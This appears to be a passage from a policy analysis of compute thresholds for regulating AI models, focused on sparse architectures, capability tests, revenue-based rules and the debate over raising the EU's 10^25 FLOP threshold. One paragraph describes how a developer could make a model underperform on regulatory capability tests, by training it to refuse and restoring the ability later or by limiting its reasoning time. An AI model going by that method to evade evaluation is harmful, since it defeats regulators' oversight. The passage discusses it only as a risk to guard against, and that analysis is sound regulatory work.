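The cost test in California's SB 1047 made the sparsity problem worse. A sparse model takes fewer operations and less money to train, so it could fall below either the compute or the cost threshold and not be covered by the bill. In his veto message, Governor Newsom questioned whether regulation should depend on cost and computation rather than on a system's actual risks.

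### Capability tests

A capability test would treat GLM-5 and its dense equivalent alike, because the score doesn't depend on how many operations training took. It would also cover gains from better data, distillation and, if the testers allow the model enough time, extra computation when the model runs. The AI Act's preamble, as reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, already calls for benchmarks to supplement the threshold.

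Using a test as the sole trigger has two drawbacks. The test needs a finished model, which is why Heim and Koessler would put compute first. The developer also has an incentive for its model to score badly. It could train the model to refuse the relevant questions and restore the ability later, or give the model too little time to reason during the test. An independent tester can guard against this, but only with skilled staff and access to the model.

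Ansari concludes that compute is still useful for a first selection but can't be the whole system. He cites a proposal by another researcher, Watson, for a framework that weights several causes of capability. The weights would raise the same problem as a multiplier, since somebody has to justify each one.

A more modest use of tests suits sparsity well. Erben and colleagues suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute and investigating those further. They want to catch developers who underreport compute, but the same check would also flag very efficient models from honest developers.

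A regulator might use Epoch AI's benchmark method to decide which models to investigate. The method's compute estimate for the sparse DeepSeek-V2 was more than four times too high, and an error that large is a good reason to look at the model. Since the method's average error is a little over twofold, the regulator might investigate only when the estimate is at least three times the reported figure. Most dense models would then not be investigated.

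The Commission could do this under its existing powers, but the result would have no effect in California, New York and Illinois, where only compute counts.

### Rules for developers instead of models

Lawmakers could avoid the question of architecture by attaching duties to companies. If the American legislatures kept their $500 million revenue test but dropped the compute condition, a large company would have to publish a safety framework whether its models were sparse or dense.

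This would work best against deliberate avoidance by the biggest companies, since changing a model's design wouldn't change their revenue. It also fits a common view of where regulators should focus. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Chloé Touzet of SaferAI wants the Commission to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models.

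But a revenue test would have missed the case that started the argument in Europe. DeepSeek's own account of its service in early 2025 implied a theoretical income of about $560,000 a day, or $205 million a year, and its actual income was probably lower. Counted on its own, DeepSeek would have had revenue well under $500 million when R1 was among the best models in the world. A test based on spending on research and chips might do better, though sparse designs reduce that spending too. The rules would also need a way to exempt a large company's harmless models, which again requires deciding which models matter.

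### Revising the number

Every fixed threshold goes out of date, whatever happens with sparsity. Erben and colleagues think the threshold should pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they discuss three ways to keep it doing so:

- The Commission could tie it to the largest known training run, for example by setting it ten times lower.
- It could hold reviews at fixed intervals, with industry and outside experts.
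- It could give a permanent expert body the job of watching the evidence and proposing changes at any time.

An automatic link needs the least work, but developers couldn't plan around it, and a leading laboratory could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose. It also doesn't account for efficiency. With Grok-3's 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP as the largest known run, the threshold would be 4.6 × 10^25, and GLM-5 would be even further below it than it is now.

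The study recommends reviewing the threshold twice a year and tentatively favours a permanent body to do it. Training compute for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so a threshold meant to last six months should allow for compute to double. Reviewers would look at how many models the threshold covers, how capable recent models are, and how much algorithms have improved.

Better algorithms, including sparse designs, are a reason to lower the threshold, while a regulator's limited staff and society's growing ability to cope with a given level of capability are reasons to raise it. Erben and colleagues would lower it only as a last resort, because a lower threshold would cover many older models along with the efficient new ones. They recommend immediately raising it to 10^26 FLOP, and point out that the threshold needn't be perfect as long as the Commission can designate models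 below it.

### The dispute over 10^25

Before the duties began, France asked for the threshold and the other criteria to be updated by 2 August 2025. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) describe the request, made in a government document of 20 January that year, in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*. France did not explicitly ask for a higher threshold, but it also asked for more help for European AI start-ups.

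By July, policy was clearly moving toward a higher threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany had pushed for this to reduce the burden on local firms. Industry has asked for 10^26 in its submissions. Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported revising the threshold together with a rebuttal mechanism. Providers can already contest the presumption under Article 52, but only in exceptional cases.

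The Commission can change the number without a new law, by adopting a delegated act under powers that the AI Act gives it. It planned to brief member states at a meeting on 18 September 2025, and preferred to keep the matter apart from the wider simplification of EU digital rules. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on 8 July, didn't change the number, and in September Ansari listed 10^25 as still in force. There is no public sign of a delegated act since then.

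The case for raising the threshold rests mostly on the Commission's limited capacity to evaluate models. Its evaluation unit has about one person for each of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, based on the staff count in Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The table shows what a tenfold increase in the threshold would change.

| | Threshold at 10^25 FLOP | Threshold at 10^26 FLOP |
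|---|---|---|
| Models at or above it on Epoch AI's list, mostly to mid-2025 | 33 | 2 |
| Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2028 | 165 | 81 |
| Chip cost of a run at the threshold, at Clark's 2024 prices | About $10 million | About $104 million |
| Dense run that a sparse model just below it could match | 2 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 to 7 × 10^26 FLOP |

Smaller firms would clearly benefit. A $20 million training run would no longer oblige a company to evaluate its model for systemic risk or secure it against theft. Mistral's largest model, which is so close to the present threshold that it may or may not exceed it, would be well below the new one.

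Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would also widen the range of models that could use sparsity to stay below it. If sparsity cuts training compute by a factor of 3, it can bring dense runs of 1–3 × 10^25 FLOP under the current threshold. With the higher threshold, it could do the same for dense runs of 1–3 × 10^26 FLOP, a range ten times as wide that contains much more capable models.

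A higher threshold would be fairer in one respect. GLM-5 and its dense equivalent would both fall below 10^26, so the law would treat them equally by covering neither. Sparsity would then make little difference in Europe, as it has so far in the American states, but that would change as the budgets of open-weight developers grow.

Raising the threshold would also make designation harder. Any freely licensed model between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP could become exempt from giving the AI Office technical documentation, so the Commission would rely more on designation but have less information to base it on.
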